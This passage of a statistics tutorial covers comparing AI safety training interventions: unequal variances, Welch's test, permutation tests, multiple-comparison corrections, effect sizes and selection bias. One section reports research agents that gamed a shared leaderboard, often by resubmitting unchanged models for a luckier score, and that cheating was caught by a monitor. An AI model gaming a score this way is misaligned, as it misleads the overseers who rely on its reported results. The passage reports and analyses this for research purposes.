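| All four | 8.28 | 9.81 | 3 and 8 | 2.25 | 0.16 |

Adding the fourth intervention doesn't change the results for the other three, and the style runs still average 2.34 points above the neutral runs. But the within-group mean square rises from 0.14 to 1.23, because the hedge-preserving runs contribute 8.97 of the 9.81 in the within-group sum of squares. The F test uses this larger mean square as the noise estimate for every comparison, including those between interventions whose own runs barely differ from one another.

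Measurement noise probably doesn't explain the instability, because Han always took the model's most likely answer, and retesting one trained model in the same session moved its rate of stereotyped answers by only 0.013 points. The cause may lie in the training data. The hedge-preserving models had the highest error on held-out examples, which suggests that short but hedged answers were the hardest to learn. Han's tentative explanation, which the data fit but can't confirm, is that the hedges push the model towards declining to answer while the brevity pushes it towards committing to an answer. Small random differences between training runs would then determine which effect is stronger.

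Before seeing these results, Han had written a rule for interpreting them, which assigned each run to the nearest of three predicted outcomes and required all three runs to agree. Each run was nearest to a different outcome. Han concedes that the rule could hardly have worked, because with bands about 1.2 points wide around the predictions and a standard deviation of 2.12, the runs would probably have disagreed whatever the true mean was.

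### Welch's test, step by step

In 1951, B. L. Welch published a version of the F test that allows the variance to differ between interventions. It gives less weight to means that are estimated less precisely.

The first step is to calculate a weight for each intervention, its number of runs divided by its variance:

wᵢ = nᵢ/sᵢ²

This is one over the estimated variance of the intervention's mean. For Han's data:

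| Intervention | Weight | Share of total weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 206.0 | 87.2% |
| Length-matched | 15.7 | 6.6% |
| Style | 13.9 | 5.9% |
| Hedge-preserving | 0.7 | 0.3% |

The weights add up to W = 236.3. The second step is to find the grand mean using these weights:

m_w = Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ/W = −1.317

This is close to the neutral mean of −1.53, because the neutral runs have most of the weight. The third step replaces the between-group mean square with

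Σᵢ wᵢ(mᵢ − m_w)²/(k − 1) = 83.7/3 = 27.9

There is no separate noise term to divide by, since the weights already contain the variances. If those variances were exact, the 27.9 could go straight into a standard table. They are only estimates, and when one of them happens to be too small, the result is too large. The fourth step corrects for this with a quantity that grows when the influential variances come from few runs:

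Λ = Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ/W)²/(nᵢ − 1) = 1.384

F = 27.9/[1 + 2(k − 2)Λ/(k² − 1)] = 27.9/1.369 = 20.4

The last step is to find the degrees of freedom. The first number is k − 1 = 3, as before. The second is

(k² − 1)/(3Λ) = 15/4.15 = 3.6

An F ratio of 20.4 on 3 and 3.6 degrees of freedom has a p-value of about 0.01, compared with 0.16 for the same twelve scores in the ordinary test. The hedge-preserving intervention now has almost no influence on the F ratio, most of which comes from the gap between the style runs and the neutral ones.

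The new p-value depends heavily on the neutral intervention, which has 87% of the weight because its three runs scored so close together, with two tied at −1.597. But three runs give a very imprecise estimate of a variance. If the scores are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true variance extends from about a quarter of the estimate to 39 times it. For the neutral runs, the corresponding interval for the standard deviation is 0.06 to 0.76 points.

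F and p depend on which standard deviation from this range goes into the calculation. With the same means and a standard deviation of 0.45, similar to those of the length-matched and style runs, F falls to 10.1 and p rises to 0.02. At the top of the range, F is 6.3 and p is about 0.05. The form of the training answers probably affects how often the model answers, but the evidence is less precise than a single p-value of 0.01 suggests.

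### Should Welch's test be the default?

Delacre and colleagues (2019) recommend that psychologists use Welch's test instead of the ordinary F test. They simulated 3,840 combinations of group size, spread and shape of distribution. When the variances differed, Welch's test kept its false-positive rate much closer to 5% than the F test did. When the variances were equal and the scores were normally distributed, it was only slightly less likely than the F test to detect a real effect. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) had made the same argument for comparing two groups with Welch's t-test, which doesn't pool the groups' variances.

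That argument is strong for experiments with dozens of participants per group, but the smallest groups in the 2019 simulations had ten observations, and most safety experiments have fewer runs than that. According to the same paper, Welch's test can give too many false positives when groups have fewer than about 50 observations and the distributions are skewed, as those of safety scores near zero tend to be.

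Welch's test is unreliable with two or three runs, even when the scores follow a bell curve. In the earlier example of eight steady runs and two erratic ones, it lowers the false-positive rate only from the ordinary test's 19% to about 11%. Two runs of an erratic intervention sometimes score close together by chance, and the test then underestimates the uncertainty in their mean.

Welch's test can also make real effects harder to detect. In the worked example with 5, 3 and 2 runs, where the sample variances were almost equal, the ordinary test gave p = 0.016. Welch's test gives F = 6.4 on 2 and 2.9 degrees of freedom, with p = 0.09, because it estimates B's variance from only two runs, while the ordinary test pools all ten. Pooling is the better choice if the true variances are equal, but ten scores are too few to establish that.

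Welch's test is still the safer default once every intervention has enough runs to estimate its variance well, particularly if the numbers of runs are unequal. With two or three runs each, neither test is very reliable on its own. Planning equal numbers of runs is the best protection, because it limits the error from pooling the variances. A team can then report both tests and every individual score. If the two tests disagree, as they do for Han's data, the conclusion depends on what the team assumes about the noise.

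A team that uses Welch's test only when a preliminary test finds unequal variances can miss a large difference in variance. One common preliminary test replaces each score with its distance from its group's median and runs an ordinary analysis of variance on those distances. This test gives F = 2.49 and p = 0.13 on Han's twelve scores. The largest variance is about 300 times the smallest, but a team following the usual rule would find no evidence of unequal variances and use the pooled F test.

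With three runs, one of the distances is always zero, because the middle run is the median. This exaggerates the scatter of distances within each intervention and hides the differences between interventions. Critics have faulted this test for its low power in small groups of odd size. Other versions can instead find differences that don't exist. *Statistical tests for homogeneity of variance for clinical trials and recommendations* reports simulations in which Levene's test, which in its original form uses distances from the mean, had inflated error rates in small samples. The preliminary test is therefore least reliable when runs are few, which is when the choice of whether to pool matters most. Delacre, Lakens and Leys advise against this two-step procedure and recommend using Welch's test from the start.

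### Collapsed runs and scores near the limits

Sometimes one run fails so badly that it dominates the analysis. Suppose the control's last run in the worked example fulfilled 95% of harmful requests instead of 35%. The control's mean rises from 32% to 44%, so A and B look much better by comparison. But the F ratio falls from 8.01 to 0.94, and p rises from 0.016 to 0.44, because the extreme score adds far more to the within-group sum than to the between-group sum.

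This is compatible with the F test's reputation for tolerating non-normal distributions, because that reputation concerns false positives, not the ability to detect real effects. *Datos no normales*, a simulation study with three groups and many distributions, found that the test's false-positive rate remained acceptable in every case it examined.

A *rank test* limits the influence of an extreme score by replacing the scores with their ranks, from 1 for the lowest to 10 for the highest, and comparing the groups' average ranks. The most common version for several groups is the Kruskal–Wallis test. On the worked example it gives p ≈ 0.04, using the standard large-sample approximation. The result is the same whether the control's worst run scored 35% or 95%, because that run ranks tenth either way. This can be a serious drawback for a safety team, because the test treats a model that has lost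 nearly all its refusals as no worse than one that is slightly below average.

When scores are near 0% or 100%, the variances can also differ simply because the means do. An intervention with an average score of 1% cannot have runs that fall five points below the average, so its spread will usually be smaller than that of a control with an average of 30%. A common remedy is to analyse the logarithms of the scores, so that the step from 1% to 2% counts the same as the step from 10% to 20%. The *logit*, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a score p, does much the same at low scores and also stretches the scale near 100%.

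Neither works for a score of zero, which has no logarithm. Researchers often add a small amount, such as half a request, to every count, but this can have a large effect. On a benchmark of 500 requests, a model that fulfils one request scores 0.2 percentage points higher than a model that fulfils none. After the adjustment, their counts are 1.5 and 0.5, so on the log scale they are as far apart as models that score 30% and 10%.

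Transformations and ranks also change what the team is comparing. Suppose intervention X has runs that score 1%, 1% and 16%, and intervention Y has runs that score 4%, 5% and 6%:

| Measure | X | Y | Safer by this measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 6.0% | 5.0% | Y |
| Geometric mean | 2.5% | 4.9% | X |
| Median | 1% | 5% | X |
| Chance of beating a run of the other | 67% | 33% | X |
| Worst run | 16% | 6% | Y |

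*Analyzing lognormal data* explains that an analysis of logarithms compares geometric means. A rank test is closest to the fourth row. A team that expects to train one model and wants the best odds of beating the alternative may prefer X, but a team that cares about the average number of harmful requests fulfilled, or about the worst case, should prefer Y. The team should therefore choose the scale when it plans the experiment, because choosing after seeing the scores would let it pick the winner.

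Changing the scale may not make the spreads equal either. In the guide's simulations, the pooled t-test on logarithms worked reasonably well when the groups were equal in size. When both the spreads and the sizes differed, Welch's test on the logarithms controlled false positives much better. Rank-based tests can also mislead when the spreads are unequal, though some versions allow for this. In one set of simulations in *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (2022), seven rank-based tests had false-positive rates between 2.7% and 5.6% with seven observations in each group.

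### Permutation tests

AdaStop uses a *permutation test*, which takes the team's own scores as the standard of comparison instead of a bell curve. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, trace the approach to an experiment Fisher described in 1935. A colleague said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher gave her eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so someone who was only guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right.

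In a training experiment, the runs take the place of the cups. If the interventions have no effect on the scores, the label on each run is arbitrary, and any other assignment of the labels was equally likely. The team calculates F for every possible assignment. The p-value is the proportion of assignments whose F is at least as large as the observed F.

The ten runs in the worked example can be assigned five control labels, three A labels and two B labels in 10!/(5! × 3! × 2!) = 2,520 ways. Of these, 39 give an F of 8.01 or more, so p = 39/2,520 = 0.0155. The ordinary F test gives almost the same p-value, which is reassuring about its assumption of normality in this case. When there are too many assignments to list, the team can use a random sample of them, as long as it also counts the actual assignment.

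With very few runs, the p-value cannot be small, however clear the result. If each of two interventions has three runs, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels to the six runs. The most extreme outcome is complete separation, where every run of one intervention scores below every run of the other. Swapping the labels gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction, so a two-sided test counts both assignments, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With four runs of each, it is 2/70, or about 0.029.

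Han ran this test on the style and neutral interventions and got p = 0.10, the lowest value possible with six scores. A t-test on the same scores gives p ≈ 0.001. Its p-value is lower because it assumes the scores are normally distributed, which lets it use the size of the gap as well as the order of the scores. Six runs are too few to check that assumption.

Han argues that other evidence makes up for the weak p-value. The style runs all raised the answer rate and the neutral runs all lowered it, the two sets of scores don't overlap, and the gaps remain when Han allows for variation in the choice of questions. The lack of overlap adds nothing, because the p-value of 0.10 already reflects it. Han acknowledges that allowing for the choice of questions supports conclusions only about these six trained models, not about what a seventh would do. The consistent shifts in opposite directions from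 the original model are more informative, though they too rest on three runs of each kind.

A joint test of the three stable interventions is more powerful. There are 1,680 ways to assign the three intervention labels to nine runs, with three runs each. Han's scores are the most extreme possible, with all the neutral runs lowest, the length-matched runs in the middle and the style runs highest. Six assignments give this same grouping, one for each order of the three labels, so p = 6/1,680, or about 0.004.

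A permutation test does not by itself correct for unequal variances. It assumes that every assignment of labels to runs was equally likely, which is true only if the interventions have identical score distributions. Two interventions with the same mean but different spreads violate this assumption, because an extreme score probably came from the one with the larger spread. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, show that the test can then reject far too often, and that more data does not help if the group sizes stay unequal.

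Their formulas give exact figures for the example with variances of 4 and 16. Shuffling the labels makes both groups resemble draws from a blend of the two distributions. With eight runs of the steady intervention and two of the other, the blend has a variance of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4. The difference between the shuffled group means then has a variance of 6.4 × (1/8 + 1/2) = 4.0, but the real difference has a variance of 8.5. Even with thousands of runs in the same proportions, the test would give false positives about 18% of the time. With equal numbers of runs, the shuffled and real differences would have the same variance.

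Chung and Romano address this problem by changing the statistic that is recomputed each time the labels are shuffled. The team divides the difference in means by a standard error that uses each group's own variance, as in Welch's test. For several interventions, it can use the weighted sum from the third step of Welch's test. The permutation test is then exact when the distributions are identical and approximately correct in large samples when only the means are equal.

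The approximation can be poor in small samples. One of Chung and Romano's simulations compared medians instead of means, using groups with equal medians but very different spreads. The remedy reduced the false positive rate from 23% to 6% with 101 observations in each group, but only from 15.2% to 14.6% with groups of 13 and 21. A team with three or five runs per intervention can't rely on the large-sample result.

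### Instability as a safety result

Unequal variance makes means harder to compare, but it can also be the more important finding. Han's length-matched and hedge-preserving interventions have nearly the same mean, −0.49 and −0.48 points, so a table of averages would make them look equivalent. But one hedge-preserving run gave 2.5 points fewer unjustified answers than the original model, and another gave 1.7 points more. A developer who trained only once could not know in advance whether to expect an improvement or a decline.

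The evidence for this instability is fairly strong despite the small number of runs. The variance between hedge-preserving runs is 32 times the pooled variance of the other three interventions. On 2 and 6 degrees of freedom, this ratio has a p-value of about 0.0006, or 0.0025 after correcting for having picked the most variable of the four interventions. Unlike the median-based test, this calculation relies heavily on the results being normally distributed, so a few more runs would confirm the finding better than any further analysis.

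An unstable intervention can be riskier even if its average is better. Suppose a company will not release a model that fulfils more than 30% of harmful requests. Intervention X has a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and Y has a mean of 23% and a standard deviation of 6. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 0.6% of X's runs will exceed the limit, compared with 12% of Y's. An analysis of variance with enough runs would correctly show that Y has the lower mean, but a company that can afford only one run should probably choose X.

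The spread between seeds is sometimes so large that the mean describes almost no individual model. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied whether a computer can prove that a neural network is robust, meaning that small changes to a given input won't change the network's output. Across ten seeds, the measured robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 points, and the best and worst seeds were 83 points apart. By contrast, in earlier work that the paper cites, 50 seeds of an image classifier differed by at most 0.5 points in accuracy.

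A developer facing this much variation could train several models and release the safest, but this helps only if the safest model in one test is also safe in others. In the robustness study, the correlation between seeds' results on two sets of data was 96% in one case and 45.5% in another, so the researchers do not conclude that robustness carries over reliably. A run selected by its score needs another test on new prompts, because part of its advantage may be luck on the original ones.

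A few good runs are also weak evidence that bad ones are rare. If one run in ten collapses, three runs will all look fine 73% of the time. When a bad run does appear, an average can hide it. Scores of 2%, 2% and 26% have a mean of 10%, the same as scores of 9%, 10% and 11%. With so few runs, printing every score takes no more room than printing a mean and a standard deviation, and it shows the reader the 26%.

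## From the overall test to a claim about one intervention

The F ratio of 8.01 in the worked example is evidence that at least some of the interventions differ, but not that A works, because B's low scores alone could have produced a large F. To make a claim about A, the team has to compare A with something specific and allow for the other comparisons it could have reported instead.

### Contrasts

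A *contrast* is a weighted sum of the intervention means whose weights add up to zero. If the means are ordered control, A, B, the weights 1, −1, 0 give the control's mean minus A's. The weights 1, −½, −½ compare the control's mean with the average of A's and B's.

NIST gives the standard error of a contrast with weights cᵢ, which allows for unequal numbers of runs:

standard error = √(within-group mean square × Σᵢ cᵢ²/nᵢ)

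For control minus A, the standard error is √(8 × (1/5 + 1/3)) = 2.07 points, so the difference of 5 points gives t = 5 / 2.07 = 2.42. The team compares this with a t distribution with N − k = 7 degrees of freedom, the same number that the noise estimate has.

| Contrast | Difference (points) | Standard error | t | p | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control − A | 5 | 2.07 | 2.42 | 0.046 | 0.1 to 9.9 |
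| Control − B | 9 | 2.37 | 3.80 | 0.007 | 3.4 to 14.6 |
| A − B | 4 | 2.58 | 1.55 | 0.17 | −2.1 to 10.1 |
| Control − average of A and B | 7 | 1.81 | 3.87 | 0.006 | 2.7 to 11.3 |

The last contrast is the most precise because it uses all ten runs. It supports the claim that the two methods reduce harmful compliance on average, but not a claim about either method individually.

The relevant evidence for whether B is better than A is the direct comparison between them, not the fact that B's p-value is much smaller than A's. That comparison gives p = 0.17, which is inconclusive.

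The result for A is fragile because it depends on B's runs, which contribute to the noise estimate even when the team compares only A with the control. Without B's runs, the within-group mean square happens to stay at 8.0, so t is still 2.42, but the degrees of freedom drop to six and p rises to 0.052.

### Correcting for several comparisons

If all three interventions in the example had the same true mean, testing the three pairs at the 0.05 threshold would give at least one false positive about 11% of the time. With ten interventions there are 45 pairs, and the chance is about 60%. The probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests is called the *family-wise error rate*. The usual corrections keep it at 5% by requiring a larger t for significance.

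The Tukey–Kramer method compares every pair of groups. Its threshold is based on how large the biggest gap between any two means tends to be when no true differences exist. Tukey's original version requires equal group sizes, as Penn State's *Tukey Test for Pairwise Mean Comparisons* explains, but Tukey–Kramer allows unequal sizes by calculating a separate standard error for each pair. Dunnett's method compares each intervention only with the control. It makes fewer comparisons, so the correction is smaller, as JMP's *Multiple Comparisons* points out.

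| Method | Comparisons covered | Smallest significant t | p for A against control | p for B against control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | One, chosen in advance | 2.36 | 0.046 | 0.007 |
| Dunnett | Each intervention with the control | 2.78 | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| Tukey–Kramer | Every pair | 2.95 | 0.10 | 0.016 |

B is significantly better than the control by all three methods. A is significantly better only without a correction.

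The right method depends on what the team set out to claim. If it ran the experiment to find out which safety methods beat the control, Dunnett's method fits, and the evidence is too weak to conclude that A does. If it also wants to rank A against B, it needs Tukey–Kramer. If it named A against the control as its one main comparison before seeing any scores, it can use the uncorrected result.

A planned comparison doesn't need a significant F first. Suppose a team trains six interventions three times each, mainly to compare the first two. Those two have means of 32 and 26, the other four all have means of 29, and the within-group mean square is again 8. The overall test gives F = 1.35 and p = 0.31, because it spreads the difference over five degrees of freedom. The planned contrast gives t = 2.60 on 12 degrees of freedom and p = 0.023. Requiring a significant F would discard this valid result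 because the team also trained four other interventions. Dunnett's and Tukey's methods don't need a significant F either, since each controls the family-wise error rate on its own.

Fisher's *least significant difference*, an older procedure, allows uncorrected comparisons of all pairs, but only after a significant F. With exactly three interventions, this keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. If all three true means are equal, F is significant only 5% of the time. If one differs from the other two, the team could make a false claim about only one pair. By this rule A does beat the control, since F was significant and the uncorrected p-value is 0.046.

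The protection fails with four or more interventions. One very effective intervention can make F significant almost every time, and comparisons among three others with equal true means will then produce at least one false positive about 12% of the time in a large experiment.

It is therefore defensible to call A either significant or not significant, depending on the procedure. A team should choose its procedure before seeing the scores, because trying several and reporting the one it likes removes the protection against false positives. Whichever result it gets, it should report the 5-point difference and its confidence interval.

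### When the variances differ

All of these comparisons use the pooled noise estimate, so they have the same problems it does when some interventions vary more between runs than others. The Games–Howell method adapts Tukey–Kramer to that situation. It uses only the variances of the two interventions in each comparison and adjusts the degrees of freedom to match, as the University of Vermont's *unequal ns and mult comp* describes.

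Han's bias experiment shows the benefit of Games–Howell. One of the four interventions was extremely unstable, which inflated the pooled noise estimate for the other three. With pooling, the 2.34-point gap between the style and neutral runs gives t = 2.59, below the Tukey threshold of 3.20. Games–Howell leaves out the unstable intervention's variance and gives t = 8.5, above its threshold of about 6.

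The threshold is that high because each variance comes from only three runs. In the worked example, where B has two runs, the same problem outweighs any benefit of using Games–Howell. Its comparison of the control with B has 1.9 degrees of freedom, and p rises from 0.016 to about 0.12. The method is a good replacement when variances differ and every intervention has enough runs to estimate its own variance.

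### Several benchmarks

Testing the same models on more benchmarks also creates more chances for a false positive. Holm's correction can be applied to any set of p-values. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With six tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and treats that result and all those with larger p-values as not significant.

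Suppose the team compares B with the control on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | p | Holm threshold | Significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0067 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0090 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0125 | No |
| 4 | 0.041 | not needed | No |
| 5 | 0.30 | not needed | No |
| 6 | 0.62 | not needed | No |

Without a correction, four benchmarks would count as significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/6, so only the first would be significant. Holm's method controls the family-wise error rate just as strictly and never yields fewer significant results than Bonferroni.

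Both methods work even if the tests are related, which matters here because the same ten models take every benchmark, and a run that is unusually compliant on one will often be so on another. If the team wants to compare both A and B with the control on all six benchmarks, it has twelve p-values to sort. It can avoid much of this correction by naming one benchmark in advance as the main test and presenting the others as exploratory.

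### Measuring the size of an effect

Since a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, researchers often report an effect size beside it, such as eta squared, the between-group share of the total sum of squares:

η² = 128.1/184.1 = 0.70

Even when the interventions make no difference, this share averages (k − 1)/(N − 1), or 0.22 here. To see why, imagine shuffling the ten scores at random among the interventions, so that the labels mean nothing. The total sum of squares, T, stays the same. Each group is then a random draw from the ten scores without replacement, and its mean has variance

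[T/(N − 1)] × (1/nᵢ) × (1 − nᵢ/N)

around the grand mean. The between-group sum multiplies each squared distance by nᵢ, which cancels the 1/nᵢ. Its average is therefore

[T/(N − 1)] × Σᵢ(1 − nᵢ/N) = T × (k − 1)/(N − 1)

since the nᵢ add up to N. Dividing by T gives the average of η². The argument needs neither equal group sizes nor a bell curve.

Omega squared subtracts the part of the between-group sum that noise alone would be expected to produce:

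ω² = [between-group sum − (k − 1) × within-group mean square]/(total sum + within-group mean square)

For the worked example, this is (128.1 − 16)/(184.1 + 8) = 0.58. When F is below 1, the formula gives a negative number, which researchers usually report as zero. In the machinery study, which had five network designs with five seeds each, the correction would lower the published 63% to about 55%.

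### What a share of variance leaves out

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, used both measures to study how much benchmark scores depend on the way researchers run the test. They tested three released open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. For each benchmark they varied the prompt's wording (four templates), the randomness in generating answers (three settings) and the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five). This gave 108 scores for each of the four benchmarks where the models wrote free-form answers.

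Li and colleagues used η² to divide the variance between the models and the testing choices, because its shares add up to 100%:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Model | Testing choices | Interactions | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ | Social bias | 9.1% | 34.7% | 44.8% | 11.4% |
| ToxiGen | Recognising implicit hate speech | 1.8% | 26.6% | 48.4% | 23.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 25.4% | 18.7% | 41.0% | 14.9% |
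| XSTest | Needless refusals | 9.3% | 22.2% | 53.9% | 14.6% |

An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another factor, for example when a prompt template helps one model and hurts another. A separate breakdown of the individual testing choices used ω², so that differences that noise could explain would not be attributed to a choice.

The testing choices accounted for more of the variation than the model did on three of the four benchmarks. On XSTest, Li and colleagues could produce all six rankings of the three models just by changing how they ran the test. These results are a strong reason to test every intervention in exactly the same way.

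Each model comes from a single training run, so its share in the decomposition combines the effect of its developer's recipe with training-seed noise, and the analysis can't separate the two. It also can't estimate measurement noise separately, because Li and colleagues averaged the five sampling seeds beforehand, leaving one score per combination, and used one fixed set of questions for each benchmark. The remainder therefore mixes noise with complicated interactions that the analysis didn't include.

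In the robustness check, the share attributed to testing choices on ToxiGen fell from 26.6% with Type II sums of squares to 7.7% with Type III. The two types should agree in a complete grid with equal counts, so the difference probably comes from how the software coded the factors.

The shares also depend on which models Li and colleagues chose. The model's share on ToxiGen is only 1.8% because these three models scored alike. Adding a much weaker fourth model would have raised that share, even with the other three models' scores unchanged.

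η² also depends on which interventions are included. In the worked example, it is 0.70 with all three interventions but 0.49 with only the control and A. Adding a much worse intervention, with scores of 58, 60 and 62, would raise it to 0.97. The control and A differ by five points in all three cases.

A share of variance such as η² can't show whether an effect is large enough to matter. If every score in the example were a tenth as large, the means would be 3.2%, 2.7% and 2.3%, and η² would still be 0.70. But B would prevent 9 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests instead of 90.

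The difference in points avoids both problems. B lowers harmful compliance by 9 points, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 14.6, and a company can weigh that against B's cost or its effect on harmless requests. The interval for A runs from 0.1 to 9.9, so A's benefit could be negligible or larger than the estimate for B. If the team makes claims about both methods, it should use the wider Dunnett intervals, which are −0.7 to 10.7 for A and 2.4 to 15.6 for B.

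### The best of many interventions

Teams often try many interventions and report the one with the best score. That score is usually better than the intervention's true average, because an intervention is more likely to rank first if its runs were lucky.

Suppose ten safety methods all have a true mean of 27%, and runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, as in the worked example. If the team trains each method once, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 22.6% on average. The method with that score will look about 4.4 points better than it is, even though the team tested every method fairly.

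Selection still exaggerates the winner's advantage when some methods really are better. Suppose the ten true means themselves have a standard deviation of 2 points, and both they and the run deviations follow bell curves. This table shows how far ahead of the average method the winner appears to be, and how much of that lead would survive retraining:

| Runs of each method | Apparent lead (points) | Real lead | Luck |
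| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

When each method is run only once, two-thirds of the top method's lead is due to luck. With more runs, the measured lead shrinks, but the true lead of the chosen method grows because the team is more likely to pick a good one.

Dunnett's correction limits the chance of declaring a useless method better than the control, even if the team looks only at the winner. It doesn't remove this bias, so the winner's estimated difference from the control remains too large.

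Selection is a bigger concern in automated research because so many methods can be tested. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 report from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and trained a small open model with each one for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the results and posted them on a shared leaderboard. Each score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect safety that the method closed, combined over three to five benchmarks.

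Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best methods with ideas from 28 human researchers. They trained each human idea with three seeds, but the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. They acknowledge that this makes the agents' result "biased upwards". On jailbreaks, the best agent method closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, the figures were 26% and 12%.

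Some arithmetic shows how much of this selection could explain. If 150 methods are equally good, the best score will be about 2.65 standard deviations above their true mean. For luck alone to produce the 57-point gap on jailbreaks, the scores would need a standard deviation of more than 20 points, which is hard to believe. The 14-point gap on sycophancy would need only about 5 points, since the agents tried 221 methods there. That is much less secure. (The humans also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.)

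A few agents tried to exploit the noise. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, as in the earlier example where a quarter of the prompts were coin tosses, the best of ten tests of one unchanged model would look 1.7 points safer than the model is. Only one of these resubmissions reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

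Removing the cheats doesn't remove the bias, though. An agent that tests 150 different methods honestly also gets 150 chances at a lucky score.

### Fresh runs for the winner

To remove this bias, the team can train the winning method again with new seeds and estimate its effect from the new runs alone. In the example with ten equal methods, three new runs of the winner would have an expected average of 27%. Including the original winning score would lower that to 25.9%, so some of the bias would remain. The team can usually keep the control's existing runs, because it didn't select them for their scores.

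If the team plans to release the winning model, a new test of that model is enough, because the released model keeps any benefit from a favourable seed. A claim about the method needs fresh training runs, because another developer won't get the same lucky seed.

Chen and colleagues took several precautions of this kind. They chose among the leading methods using a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds probing conversations with another, and made no selection based on those results. Models trained with the chosen methods were safer than the untrained models on almost every kind of behaviour. They also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which required new training. The gains on the unseen benchmark persisted, which a lucky run of the original small model can't explain.

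The top of the leaderboard was a less reliable guide. On Petri's deception scale, which runs from 1 to 10 with lower being safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, the winner 5.7, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4. The difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached a limit. Selection could also contribute, since the winner's leaderboard score probably includes more luck than that of a mid-ranked method.

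A whole search can also do well by chance. In one set of experiments on sycophancy, the agents' best method closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. But each figure came from a single search, and repeated searches under the same conditions differed by more than 6.2 percentage points, the difference between the two figures. To establish that sharing results helps, Chen and colleagues would have to repeat the whole search several times under each condition.

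Fresh runs correct for luck, but they can't show whether a method is specialised to the benchmark used to select it. In another experiment, the agents tried to make a model resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material it processes) and saw scores from only one benchmark. Chen and colleagues retrained the winning method from its code, and it closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, so the improvement was repeatable. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap. The negative figure means the training made the model worse on that benchmark.

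## How many runs are needed

The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. It depends on that size, the spread between runs and the number of runs. This table shows the power of a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 threshold for two interventions with equal numbers of runs. It assumes the noise of the worked example, a variance of 8 and so a standard deviation of 2.8 points:

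| Runs of each | 3-point gap | 5-point gap | 9-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | 18% | 42% |
| 3 | 17% | 38% | 83% |
| 5 | 32% | 69% | 99% |
| 10 | 61% | 96% | over 99% |

Three runs per condition will usually detect a nine-point gap but will miss a three-point gap five times out of six. When they detect the smaller gap, the measured gap will usually be too large, because if the team's noise estimate is about right, it has to reach 6.4 points to be significant, which is more than twice the real gap.

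Three runs per group are enough to detect a very large effect. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of training a language model, with three seeds each. On four measures, the difference between the means was 7 to 12 times the standard deviation between seeds. Welch's test gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008, which are modest for such a wide separation because three runs give only a rough estimate of each group's variance.

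### The noncentral F distribution

With three or more interventions, the power of the F test depends on how the true means are spread out. If they are all equal, F follows the ordinary F distribution. If they differ, F follows the *noncentral F distribution*, which lies further to the right. The distance it shifts depends on the *noncentrality*:

λ = Σᵢ nᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²/σ²

Here μ is the average of the true means, weighted by the number of runs in each group. The same sum appeared in the expected between-group mean square, which equals σ² × [1 + λ/(k − 1)]. Power is the probability that a noncentral F with k − 1 and N − k degrees of freedom exceeds the usual threshold. SAS's *The POWER Procedure* gives this as an exact result for groups of unequal size if the scores are normal with equal variance.

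Suppose the true means in the worked example were 30 for the control, 28 for A and 26 for B. With 5, 3 and 2 runs, λ = 24.4/8 = 3.05 and the power is only 23%, so a team would miss these effects about three times in four. Raising the power to 81% with equal groups would take 11 runs per group, or 33 in all.

### A formula for two interventions

For two interventions with n runs each, there is a formula simple enough to use by hand:

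n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/Δ²

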